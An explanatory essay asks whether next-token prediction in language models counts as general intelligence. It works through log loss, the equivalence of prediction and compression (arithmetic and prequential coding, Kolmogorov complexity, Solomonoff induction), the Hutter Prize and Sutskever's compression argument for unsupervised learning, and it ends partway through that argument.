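# Whether next-token prediction counts as general intelligence, and how it relates to data compression and meta-learning

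## What next-token prediction is and what is being asked about it

Next-token prediction is the task on which large language models, the systems inside chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their training. A model receives the start of a text and assigns a probability to each token, or piece of text, that could come next. A training program compares those probabilities with the actual next token, adjusts the model slightly, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. No step explicitly measures factual accuracy, reasoning or usefulness. Yet systems first trained this way can translate, write software and prove theorems, and researchers disagree about whether predicting text well is general intelligence, produces it, or does neither.

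People disagree partly because they use "next-token predictor" to mean a training task, the raw model it produces, or the finished assistant that a company sells. A claim that is true of the raw model can be false of the assistant.

### Tokens, probabilities and log loss

A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of a word. In *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), the mathematician Geordie Williamson splits the sentence "I've never tickled an echidna!" into ten tokens. "Tickled" becomes "tick" and "led", "echidna" becomes "ech", "id" and "na", and the exclamation mark is a separate token. A model's input and output consist only of tokens from a fixed list, called its vocabulary. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six fully open language models, the larger of which have a vocabulary of 250,624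 tokens. Given the text "The ferry leaves at", one of these larger models outputs each token's probability of coming next, and the 250,624 probabilities add up to one. It might assign 0.3 to "noon", 0.2 to "six", and almost nothing to "ech".

The score depends on only one entry in that list, the probability p that the model gave to the token that came next. Log loss is minus the logarithm of p, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. The loss is 1 bit when p is 0.5, about 6.6 bits when p is 0.01, and close to 0 when p is 0.99. Before training, a model spreads its probability almost evenly, so with a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens its loss is about 17.9 bits per token.

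Why a logarithm? The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given everything before it, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. If three tokens in a row had probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.01, the passage had probability 0.00125 and the losses add up to 1 + 2 + 6.6 = 9.6 bits. (The same total is, near enough, the code length of the passage, the number of bits a compressor would need to store it with the model's help.)

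Log loss also heavily penalizes false confidence. Suppose a phrase continues one way in 70% of cases and another way in 30%. A model that outputs probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.88 bits, while a model that outputs 0.99 and 0.01 averages about 2 bits, because its loss is so large whenever the less common continuation occurs. No model can average below 0.88 bits here, because the text itself is unpredictable. This minimum is the entropy of the text, and it means that even a perfect predictor has a loss above zero.

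Next-token prediction applies one scoring rule to guesses of very different difficulty. Williamson contrasts a passage about a monkey called Genius, which opens a 1909 algebra book, with a proof from a graduate geometry textbook. In the first, a reader can make only a loose guess at the next word. In the second, the missing token is the name of a particular point. A reader who knows what proofs look like can tell that a point comes next, but only one who follows the geometry can be nearly certain which point. Williamson concludes that a system that is very good at next-token prediction must have some sort of understanding. This conclusion seems hard to deny for a predictor that consistently gets such tokens right. But training lowers the average loss, and tokens that depend on a geometric argument are a small part of any large collection of text, so a low average loss does not by itself show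 that a model predicts them well.

### How a model trains and how it writes

In one training step, the program takes a batch of text, about 34 million tokens for *K2-Horizon*'s largest model. At every position, the model outputs its probabilities for the next token, and the program computes the log loss from the probability given to the token that is actually there. It then averages the loss over the batch. This model has some 379 billion weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its outputs. For each weight, the program uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change would lower the average loss. It nudges the weights accordingly and fetches the next batch. The K2 Team ran about 450,000 of these steps, for a total of 15.1 trillion tokens.

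The early stages are easy to see in a small model. Williamson reproduces samples from one at successive points in its training on Shakespeare, each continuing the words "to be or not". After 200 steps the continuation is a jumble of letters. After 1,000 it contains English words and a speech heading with Coriolanus's name, and after 2,400 it looks like Shakespeare at a glance but makes little sense.

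To generate any text, a language model needs a second program that runs the model on the prompt, draws one token at random in proportion to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. In the ferry example, this program would draw "noon" in about three runs out of ten.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, did a version of next-token prediction by hand in 1948. As Williamson tells it, Shannon opened a book at a random page, read until he found the current word, wrote down the word that followed, and repeated the process with that word. The resulting text reads smoothly from each word to the next but doesn't stay on any subject, because each choice depends on only one preceding word. This kind of counting soon fails when more preceding words are taken into account. When Williamson wrote the lecture, Google found no page containing the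 words "tickled an echidna", so no table of frequencies could give a probability for the next word. A neural network still has to output one, using what it has learned from other contexts, and much of the dispute over intelligence is about what it has learned.

### The task, the base model and the agent

A model trained only to predict the next token is called a base model. It continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper. Williamson warns that such a model is liable to produce insults, lies or gibberish about as often as they appear in the part of the internet it learned from. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, attributes the problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token on a web page is a different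 goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

Post-training closes that gap. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical handbook on post-training, divides it into three kinds of work. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, and is still next-token prediction, but on chosen text. Preference tuning uses a learned model of which answers people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards scores answers with a program, such as a unit test or a check on the final answer. These choices greatly affect the resulting model. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes models, follows one base model, OLMo 3 7B, through three separate lines of post-training: one aimed at explicit reasoning, one aimed at conversation, and one that applies reinforcement learning directly, without example answers.

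Reward-based training departs furthest from predicting existing text, because the model writes the text it is trained on. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a clear example. Starting from a base model, the training program sampled 16 attempts at each question and rewarded mainly a correct final answer, with no example answer to copy. It scored each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and only correctness is rewarded, each correct one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program then updated the model to make the tokens of the better attempts more probable and those of the worse ones less so. During training, the model's average score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Researchers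 disagree about how much of that gain is new ability and how much was latent in the base model.

*Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors* (McGoldrick, 2026) gives this as the reason to drop the label for finished models. It compares two chess programs. One has trained on grandmasters' games and outputs the move a grandmaster would probably play. The other has explored every possible game and plays the move most likely to win. Both produce one move at a time, but only the first is predicting anyone's moves. The comparison is right about the change of target but overstates the exploration, because 16 attempts at a question, all starting from tendencies the base model learned from existing text, are far from exhaustive.

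Astral Codex Ten's essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) objects to the label "next-token predictor" even for the prediction stage of training. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and on one influential theory the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input, yet we don't conclude that a person doing algebra is just predicting sensations. The task that shaped a system does not settle what goes on inside it. This is a fair reply to anyone who argues that a system merely predicts because it was trained to predict, but it gives no reason to think that what goes on inside is intelligent.

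The distinction between a base model and a finished one has become less clear. The K2 Team generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the main stage of training. They then trained the model with the same next-token objective on another 1.9 trillion tokens, which included records of AI agents working through programming tasks. Other companies' finished models produced many of those records. So a base model of 2026 may have learned, purely by prediction, from the output of systems that had gone through reward-based training. This makes it harder than it was in 2020 to say what prediction achieves on its own.

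### Learning from the prompt

Much of the debate's interest comes from in-context learning, a base model's ability to get better at a task from material in the prompt without any change to its weights. For example, given the prompt "bread: pain, milk: lait, cheese:", a good base model puts most of its probability on "fromage". The prompt doesn't mention French or contain an instruction to translate, but the two examples are enough to specify the task.

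The term comes from the OpenAI group that built GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested the model with anywhere from zero to about a hundred examples. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. They described this as a form of meta-learning, in which slow training on a huge variety of text produces a system that adapts quickly to whatever it is given. However, a footnote leaves open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. The "Bread: pain" example doesn't help settle this, because the training text is full of French vocabulary.

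### What "general" means, and where people disagree

The word "general" usually covers both breadth across domains and competence on tasks that a system has not met before. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes measuring it with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. According to Johnson's summary for the University of California, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, in a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, ask for breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth in each. A system could have breadth without much competence on new tasks, simply because its training text covered nearly everything.

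Generality is different from high ability. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser points out that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. The article appeared in September 2026, after OpenAI had suggested that its Astra model might amount to AGI. Musser notes that AGI arrived years ago by some older definitions, while by others it is still missing essential parts.

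With the terms fixed, the dispute comes down to three questions.

One tradition in the theory of computation holds that predicting well is the same thing as being intelligent. On this view, predicting a text well means finding the regularities that let it be stored in few bits, and intelligence consists of finding regularities. Others hold that how a system arrives at its outputs matters too. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, argues that a big enough look-up table could give all the right answers without any intelligence. Vannacci (2026), replying to Chen's group in *AI and the human mind*, argues that the known mechanism of language models already explains their behaviour, so there is no need to infer intelligence from that behaviour. Test scores alone cannot settle the dispute, because the parties disagree about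 what a score is evidence of.

*Does training on prediction produce an intelligent system?* One can answer yes while denying that prediction is itself intelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, thinks that predicting words is a special task because mastering it takes world knowledge as well as grammar. He and Peter Norvig had already argued in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that language models had achieved generality. Chen's group thinks that current models have general intelligence insofar as individual humans do. Some of the group's evidence, such as gold-medal performance at olympiads, comes from post-trained systems, so it cannot show what prediction did by itself. Joscha Bach, whom Musser also interviewed, objects that a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the entire internet first.

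Researchers disagree about whether such training is enough by itself. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that imitating people need not limit a model to human level. He argued that one could ask a good enough predictor what a person of exceptional insight would do, and it might well extrapolate correctly even if no such person exists. In a later interview with Patel, in 2025, he said that existing models generalize inadequately. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, denies that scaling up language models will lead to human-level AI. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, estimates in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026) that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. He is trying to build agents that learn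 continuously from their own experience instead of from human experience.

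## Why predicting and compressing are the same task

### Shannon's guessing game

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon tested how predictable English is by asking a person to guess an unfamiliar passage one symbol at a time. Each symbol was one of the 26 letters or a space, and the person learned the right answer after each guess. In one passage, the guesser got 89 of 129 symbols right and made most of the mistakes at the beginnings of words and syllables.

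Shannon then rewrote the passage with a dash for every correct guess and the true letter for every wrong one. "THE ROOM WAS NOT VERY LIGHT" became `----ROO------NOT-V-----I---`. The second line contains the same information as the first, even though most of the letters are gone. An identical twin of the guesser, who always made the same guess in the same situation, could restore the passage by guessing each letter in turn, keeping the guess wherever there is a dash and otherwise using the letter shown. Replacing the twins with two copies of a prediction program gives a working compressor.

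In a second version, the person kept guessing each symbol until they got it right. Of 102 symbols, 79 took one guess, 8 took two, and 8 took more than five. Replacing each symbol with its number of guesses turns the passage into a list of mostly 1s, which can be stored in few bits.

Shannon also used the counts to estimate the entropy of English. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.70 bits. Taking into account the frequencies of single letters lowers this to 4.14 bits, pairs to 3.56, and triples to about 3.3. A person who had seen the previous 100 letters guessed the next one correctly on the first try 80 times in 100. From the counts, Shannon calculated that the entropy was between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. The samples all came from one biography of Thomas Jefferson, and Shannon warned of considerable sampling error.

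The range is wide partly because a guess shows which letter a person thinks most likely but not how confident they are. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, had people bet on the next letter at odds of 27 for 1. Someone who stakes a fraction p of their money on the letter that comes next multiplies their money by 27p. The logarithm of the final winnings is therefore a sum of terms in log p. Cover and King use it to estimate entropy, and their estimate is the gambler's average log loss, which training also lowers in a language model.

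### From probabilities to bits

A message's probability determines how many bits an efficient code should give it. A code gives each possible message its own string of bits, called a codeword. If no codeword is the beginning of another, a receiver always knows where each one ends, but only a few codewords can be short. For example, if "0" is a codeword, no other codeword can start with 0, which rules out half of all bit strings. In general, a codeword of L bits uses up a share of 2^(−L), and the shares cannot add up to more than one. Probabilities also cannot add up to more than one, so codewords are shortest on average when each message's share is about equal to its probability. A message with probability p then has a codeword of about log₂(1/p) bits.

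Shannon's source coding theorem shows that no code can use fewer bits on average than the entropy of the source. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, give the other half of the proof, which shows that using log₂(1/p) bits, rounded up to a whole number, for each message of probability p produces a code whose average length is less than one bit above the entropy. A code built on wrong probabilities is longer on average, and the excess equals the excess log loss, which is about 1.1 bits per prediction for the overconfident model in the earlier 70–30 example.

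Giving every token its own codeword would still waste bits. A token with probability 0.99 has a log loss of about 0.014 bits, but its codeword would need at least one bit. Arithmetic coding avoids this by encoding the entire text as a single number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a sender and receiver have the same model, and the sender wants to transmit the word TAXI, which takes 32 bits at the usual eight bits per letter. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. For each letter of the word, it divides the current interval among the possible letters, in alphabetical order and in proportion to the probabilities the model gives them, and keeps only the part that belongs to the actual letter.

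| Letter | Probability, given the letters before it | Its part of the current interval | Interval kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1/2 | second half | 0.5 to 1 |
| A | 1/4 | first quarter | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| X | 1/2 | second half | 0.5625 to 0.625 |
| I | 1/8 | fourth eighth | 0.5859375 to 0.59375 |

Any number in the last interval identifies the word, so the sender needs only enough binary digits to specify a range inside that interval. Each digit halves the range. A first digit of 1 means the upper half of the interval from 0 to 1, 10 means the lower half of that, and the full 7-bit message, 1001011, means the range from 0.5859375 to 0.59375.

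The receiver reverses the process. The number lies in the second half of the interval from 0 to 1, which belongs to T, so the first letter is T. Running the model on T gives the next set of probabilities, the same division of the interval, and the letter A. The receiver continues until it has four letters. (It must know the length in advance, or the text must include an end marker.)

The width of the last interval is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/128, which is the probability the model gives to the whole word. The log losses of the four letters are 1, 2, 1 and 3 bits, which also add up to 7. The interval here is exactly a binary one, which is rare. But an interval of width p always contains a binary interval at least a quarter as wide, so the code is never more than two bits longer than the total log loss. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) gives an example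 where the last interval is not a binary one. For the string AIXI, the model's last interval runs from 0.322 to 0.341, so the log loss is about 5.7 bits, and the code has 7.

Those extra bits are added once per message, whatever its length, so total log loss and code length are practically equal for a book or a collection of web pages. Training a model to lower its log loss therefore trains it to compress. Bad predictions make the file longer but never corrupt it, as long as the encoder and decoder compute exactly the same probabilities. Delétang and colleagues used large language models this way to compress images and sound as well as text.

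### From a compressor to a predictor

A compressor can also be turned into a predictor. Because a codeword of L bits takes up a 2^(−L) share of the code space, any set of code lengths can serve as a set of probabilities. A compressor can then predict the next character of a text by compressing the text with each candidate appended and counting the bits each one adds. If the text is "The ferry leaves at n", and appending "o" adds 1 bit while appending "i" adds 3, the weights are 1/2 and 1/8, so "o" is four times as probable as "i". Dividing each weight by the total of all the weights makes the probabilities add up to one.

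Delétang and colleagues did this with gzip, a standard file-compression program that wasn't designed to predict anything. They supplied 1,948 bytes of a Wikipedia article about the House of Lords and generated the next 100 bytes one at a time. Gzip produced jumbled letters and punctuation. Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind, produced fluent sentences about peers from the same opening, even in a version with only a billion weights. The comparison is a little unfair because gzip saves space by finding long repeated strings, and that saving often doesn't show up when looking only one byte ahead.

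Goldberg and colleagues show that if a code averages a few bits more than the entropy, the predictor built from it has an expected excess log loss of at most that many bits, summed over the entire message. But they warn that a good overall compression rate does not ensure accurate predictions at each point. Giving a probability of 0.01 to a token that a careful reader would be sure of adds 6.6 bits to the code, less than one byte in a file that may be gigabytes long. The equivalence therefore holds only between total code length and total log loss, so a good compressor can still make errors on rare tokens like the one in Williamson's geometry proof.

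### Counting the model itself

So far the compressed size has left out the model, which sender and receiver both already have. By that measure, a program that contains the complete works of Shakespeare can "compress" them to a single bit. A fair measure has to include everything the receiver needs to decode the message.

The obvious method is to send the model's weights first and then the data, encoded using the model. This is a two-part code, and its length is the size of the model plus the log loss of the data. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) shows that this can take far more bits than using no model. Its example is sending the correct labels for MNIST, a collection of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, to someone who already has the images. Without a model, each label takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, for a total of about 199,000 bits. A neural network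 can predict nearly all the labels, but its weights alone take more than 8.6 million bits when stored in the usual way.

The problem is milder for a language model with a very large training set. The weights of the largest K2-Horizon model come to about 6.1 trillion bits, at 16 bits each. That adds only 0.4 bits per token when spread over all its training tokens. The same weights would be hundreds of times larger than a one-gigabyte file.

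Prequential coding avoids sending the weights. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained network and the same training program, including the seed for any random choices.

1. The sender encodes the first batch of data with the untrained network. This takes many bits, because the predictions are poor.
2. The receiver decodes the batch. Both sides now have it, so both train their networks on it in exactly the same way and end up with identical weights.
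3. The sender encodes the second batch with the slightly better network, both sides train on that batch, and so on until the data run out.

At the end, the receiver has all the data and the fully trained model, though the sender never transmitted any weights. Blier and Ollivier used this method to compress the MNIST labels from 199,000 bits to 4,100, about 2% of the original size.

The code length here is a familiar quantity. Each batch takes as many bits as its log loss under the current network, just before the network trains on it, and an ordinary training program already computes that number at every step. Suppose a run has five batches of 1,000 tokens, with average losses of 12, 7, 5, 4 and 4 bits per token. The total code length is 1,000 × (12 + 7 + 5 + 4 + 4) = 32,000 bits. On a graph of loss against the number of tokens seen, this total is the area under the curve. (The calculation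 assumes that every batch is new. On a second pass through the same data, the loss no longer measures the cost of sending anything.)

A network that learns quickly therefore produces a shorter code than one that reaches the same final loss more slowly. This can put large networks at a disadvantage, because they may predict badly when they have seen little data. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, one of Blier and Ollivier's networks predicted new labels better than chance after 1,000 examples, but it needed 5,000 to offset its poor early predictions.

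The same curve gives a rough idea of how much the model has learned. In the example, the final network would need about 4 bits per token, or 20,000 bits for all the data. The other 12,000 bits are the area between the curve and the final loss. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls this difference the regret of the code, and Blier and Ollivier interpret it as the information about the data that the trained weights contain. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out that the difference is small for random data, where the loss never falls, and for very simple data, where the loss falls at once and stays low. It is large when the model continues to learn new structure for a long time. They call the estimate a heuristic, since subtracting one code length from another does not give a code for the model alone.

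*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a compact code for a trained model. A prequential code stores the exact training data, including unpredictable detail that mostly has little effect on the model. In the newer method, the model being trained generates candidate training samples, and a second, better-informed model chooses which ones the first trains on. The code records only these choices, and each takes few bits when the two models' predictions are similar. For language models with a near-optimal balance of size and data, the code needs about 1 bit per weight, compared with up to 4 for the best established methods of storing weights compactly. A model's size on disk is therefore a poor guide to how much it has learned.

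### The shortest program and the ideal predictor

A prequential code is in effect a short program, made up of the training code and the compressed data, that prints the original data. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string and then stops. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a loop of a few characters prints them all. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) explains that the prequential code length plus the length of the learning program is an upper limit on the data's complexity.

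Ordinary compressors can be far from the ideal. Goldberg and colleagues give the example of the binary numbers written one after another: 0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on. A very short program generates this sequence forever, but LZ78, a standard compression algorithm that looks for repeated strings, does not compress it in the long run.

Kolmogorov complexity has a counterpart in prediction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. The Solomonoff predictor averages the predictions of every program that can make predictions. A program q that is L(q) bits long gets a starting weight of 2^(−L(q)), so each extra bit halves its weight. The probability of a text x is then

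S(x) = the sum, over all programs q, of 2^(−L(q)) × q(x),

where q(x) is the probability that program q gives to the text. As the text comes in, programs that predicted it well gain influence over the average, and the others lose it.

A strong guarantee follows in two lines, which Delétang and colleagues set out. Every term in the sum is zero or more, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms:

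S(x) ≥ 2^(−L(q)) × q(x).

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns probabilities into code lengths:

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + L(q).

For every computable predictor q and every text x, the Solomonoff predictor's total log loss on x is at most L(q) bits higher than q's. This requires no assumption about where the text came from, and the limit does not grow with the length of the text. If the best predictor of English were a program of one megabyte, or 8 million bits, then over a trillion tokens the Solomonoff predictor's loss would be at most 0.000008 bits per token higher.

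A trained language model is a computable predictor, so the bound covers it, but the bound is loose because the model's weights take up trillions of bits. Prequential coding gives a tighter bound. It treats the untrained network and its training program together as a predictor that learns as it goes. This predictor's program might take up only a few megabytes, and its total log loss is the area under the training curve. The Solomonoff predictor's code length for the same data can therefore exceed that area by at most those few megabytes.

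Goldberg and colleagues apply this to single predictions. Suppose a program of s bits describes the random process that produces the text. The predictor's expected total excess log loss is then at most about s bits, however long the text is, so serious errors must become rare. With s = 1,000, a standard inequality relating log loss to errors in probability implies that the expected number of positions where the predictor gets some probability wrong by more than 0.1 is at most about 35,000, even if the text is infinitely long.

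### The limits of the ideal

Nobody can run the Solomonoff predictor, and no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose one could. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is above a billion bits. That program would be a description of the string far shorter than a billion bits, which is a contradiction. Finding a short program for a string proves that its complexity is at most that program's length, but there is no general way to tell whether a shorter program exists. Finzi and colleagues cite Gregory Chaitin's theorem that every formal proof system has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, and cannot prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds it.

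Complexity also depends on the programming language. An interpreter lets programs in one language run in another, so the two complexities of any string differ by at most the length of an interpreter. That constant is negligible for a trillion tokens, but it can exceed the complexity of a short string. Someone could even design a language in which one chosen string has a one-bit program, so which of two short texts is simpler can depend on the language. The Solomonoff predictor's starting weights also depend on this arbitrary choice.

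No lossless compressor can shorten every string of n bits, because there are 2ⁿ of them and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings. Finzi and colleagues give a bound showing that fewer than one string in a thousand has a program at least 10 bits shorter than itself. Every compressor therefore relies on its data having a particular kind of regularity, and so does every predictor. A neural network can memorize random labels for its training images with 100% accuracy, but this doesn't help it predict the next label, and Blier and Ollivier prove that almost no such set of labels can be compressed by more than a few bits.

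The most serious limit for real systems is computing time. Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long the shortest program takes to run. A good pseudorandom number generator is a short program with a short secret seed, so its output has low complexity. Yet if modern cryptography is sound, no practical predictor without the seed can predict that output noticeably better than chance.

Limited computing power also makes the order of the data matter. In theory, a text has the same total entropy read forwards or backwards. But when Shannon had a person guess the letters of a text, they did slightly worse backwards, getting 66 right on the first guess compared with 70 forwards. Finzi and colleagues found a lasting gap with a simple rule that repeatedly updates a row of binary cells. A network that predicted the final row from the first reached the lowest possible loss, while one that predicted the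 first from the final did not.

Finzi and colleagues use AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, to illustrate a gap in the classical theory. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games. The rules of chess and the learning algorithm fit into a short program, so by Kolmogorov's measure the trained network contains almost no information beyond them. Finzi and colleagues reject this conclusion and propose a measure called epiplexity, which counts only the structure that a predictor with limited computation can extract from data. By this measure, computation alone can create information that such a predictor can learn.

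## The view that compressing well is intelligence

The equivalence of prediction and compression is a theorem about code lengths. Linking it to intelligence requires a further argument, and Matt Mahoney, then at the Florida Institute of Technology, made one in 1999.

### Mahoney's alternative to the Turing test

Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, started from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine to tell which is which. Answering "What are roses?" seems to take the same knowledge of the world as filling the blank in "Roses are ___", and a text compressor works by repeatedly predicting what comes next in this way. Mahoney therefore proposed ranking programs by how far they compress a standard body of text. Unlike the imitation game, this test needs no human judges and gives the same result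 every time.

A later essay makes the argument exact. Mahoney, in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, supposes that P(s) is the probability of a person producing the string s, and that a machine can compute P for every string. Given a conversation q that ends in a question, the machine can then give each answer a with probability

P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q),

where qa is the conversation with the answer added. These are the probabilities with which a person would give each answer, so the judge has nothing to go on. A perfect compressor of human text must have exactly this P, because any other set of probabilities makes the code longer on average.

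Perfect compression is harder than passing the test. Suppose people answer a question with "red" 70% of the time and "pretty" 30% of the time. To a judge who knows these frequencies, a person's answers carry 0.88 bits of surprise on average. A machine that always answers "red" averages only 0.51 bits, so by Mahoney's criterion it scores better than a real person. The same machine would be useless as a compressor, because it gives "pretty" a probability of zero and so cannot encode that answer.

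Mahoney answers the objection that people are intelligent but cannot compress text. He argues that people can do the hard part, which is knowing that "roses are red" is likelier than "roses are rod", but not the easy part, which is reproducing exactly the same probabilities when decoding as when encoding. This seems right, but the argument only covers a perfect compressor and does not settle how much intelligence an imperfect one has.

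Mahoney gathered some evidence on imperfect compressors by running seven programs on a Thomas Hardy novel. The best needed 1.94 bits per character, whereas experiments with people had put the entropy of English at no more than 1.3. He then scrambled the novel by swapping letters within words, pairs of words, or pairs of phrases. In general, the better a program compressed the original, the more scrambling worsened its compression. This means that the better programs made more use of grammar and meaning, although none of them could have discussed the plot.

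### The Hutter Prize

The AI theorist Marcus Hutter has funded the Hutter Prize, a contest for better compression, since 2006. Its home page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, calls intelligence "a slippery concept" and file sizes "hard numbers". Entrants originally compressed 100 million bytes of English Wikipedia. Since 2020 they have had to compress a billion bytes of it, in a file called enwik9, and reproduce the file exactly.

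Hutter argues for the link between compression and intelligence in the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, a long list of questions and answers. Someone who recognises a thousand digits beginning 14159 as the decimals of π can compress them and predict the next one, while someone who takes them for random can do neither. Hutter also gives a passage about HTML and XML with twelve words missing. A reader who knows no English can guess three of them by matching patterns. A reader who knows English can guess several more, including a "two" that depends on counting the items in a list, but only a specialist is likely to get "attribute values". Readers who understand more can fill in more of the missing words, so one can delete more of the text without losing anything.

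Under the Hutter Prize rules, a program gets 10 gigabytes of memory, about 50 hours on the test machine and no graphics processor. An entry must beat the record by at least 1%, and it wins €500,000 multiplied by its percentage improvement. The score includes the size of the decompressor as well as the compressed file, so an entrant gains nothing by storing the text in the program or in the weights of a network already trained on Wikipedia.

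As of April 2026, the prize had paid out €29,945 in total, and the record was 110,793,128 bytes, about a ninth of the original size. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set that record in September 2024. A later submission, *cmix-obias*, builds on a long line of earlier compressors and adds 15 speed optimizations.

Mahoney runs a second contest on the same file with no limits on hardware. In October 2026, *tufazip* (He, 2026) described an entry that uses a neural network as its only predictor. Stored at 16 bits each, the network's 163 million weights would take up about three times as much space as the whole compressed file. The entry avoids storing them by using prequential coding, in which the decoder retrains the network as it unpacks the text. The package includes a small starter model of 4.33 megabytes and totals 105.39 megabytes. Tom's Hardware's *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed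 to 105.39MB* reports that a bigger starter model improved predictions and shrank the compressed text to 99.17 megabytes, but that the extra weights took up more space than they saved.

The trade-off between model size and prediction accuracy is the main complaint in *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay on gwern.net. Adding a terabyte of weights to improve predictions by 0.01 bits per byte reduces the total compressed size only after about 800 terabytes of text, so a contest on one gigabyte excludes nearly every important modern AI model. The essay says that GPT-5 would be "stupider than a cat" by the prize's measure, and that in 20 years the contest has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI research. This is a good objection to the contest but a weaker one to the theory, under which a large model needs a large amount of data to justify its size.

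A harder problem for the theory is that file compressors have reached the estimated human level. In 2007 Baldrson announced on Slashdot, in *Text Compressor 1% Away From AI Threshold*, that a new record of 1.319 bits per character was within 1% of the threshold for artificial intelligence, meaning the upper estimate of 1.3 for human predictors. The next winner passed that threshold in 2009 with a program that was still just a file compressor. By November 2026 a program called cmix-neif 2.0 had compressed enwik9 to 89.35 megabytes, or 0.71 bits per character. The comparison with people is inexact, because about a quarter of the file is tables, links and markup, much of it easy to predict, and Shannon's subjects saw only letters and spaces. Mahoney thought the true figure for people was nearer 1 bit. Even so, a file compressor can pass the threshold without showing any other sign of intelligence,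 so passing it doesn't establish intelligence. Ben G (2007), replying to Mahoney on a mailing list, accepted superb compression as a test for advanced AI but compared improving existing compressors step by step to trying to reach the moon with better pogo sticks.

### Sutskever's argument from two datasets

In a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, Ilya Sutskever used compression to explain why training on raw data helps with tasks that aren't part of the training. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* summarizes the talk. In supervised learning, where a model trains on labelled examples, theory guarantees that the model will do well on new examples of the same kind if it fits its training examples and has few enough adjustable parts compared with the number of examples. Sutskever knew of no such guarantee for a model that trains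 on unlabelled text and then has to classify film reviews, where the quantity that training lowers is different from the one the user cares about.

The argument goes as follows, with the film reviews as an illustration.

1. Let X be a huge collection of unlabelled text, and let Y be the labels, positive or negative, of 10,000 film reviews. (The compressor gets the reviews themselves for free.) Compress X and Y separately, then compress them together.
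2. A good compressor needs no more bits for the two together than for the two apart, since it could always ignore the connection. Say that Y takes 9,000 bits by itself but adds only 4,000 to a file that already contains X. The 5,000 bits saved measure what X and Y have in common, such as the ways in which English expresses disappointment.
3. The ideal is the shortest program that outputs Y when it is allowed to consult X. Its length is K(Y|X), where K stands for Kolmogorov complexity. No other way of exploiting X can do better by more than the length of the program that carries it out. Whoever reaches this ideal has nothing to regret. If X contained anything useful they have used it, and if X was noise then nobody could have got anything from it.
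4. A neural network cannot take an entire training set as its input, so it cannot compute anything like K(Y|X) directly. But K(X,Y) = K(X) + K(Y|X), apart from a term that grows only with the logarithm of the total. Compressing everything together is therefore as good as compressing Y with X at hand.
5. A neural network with fixed weights is a small computer program, and gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, is a search through such programs. Larger networks can express more programs, so training them comes closer to the ideal compressor.

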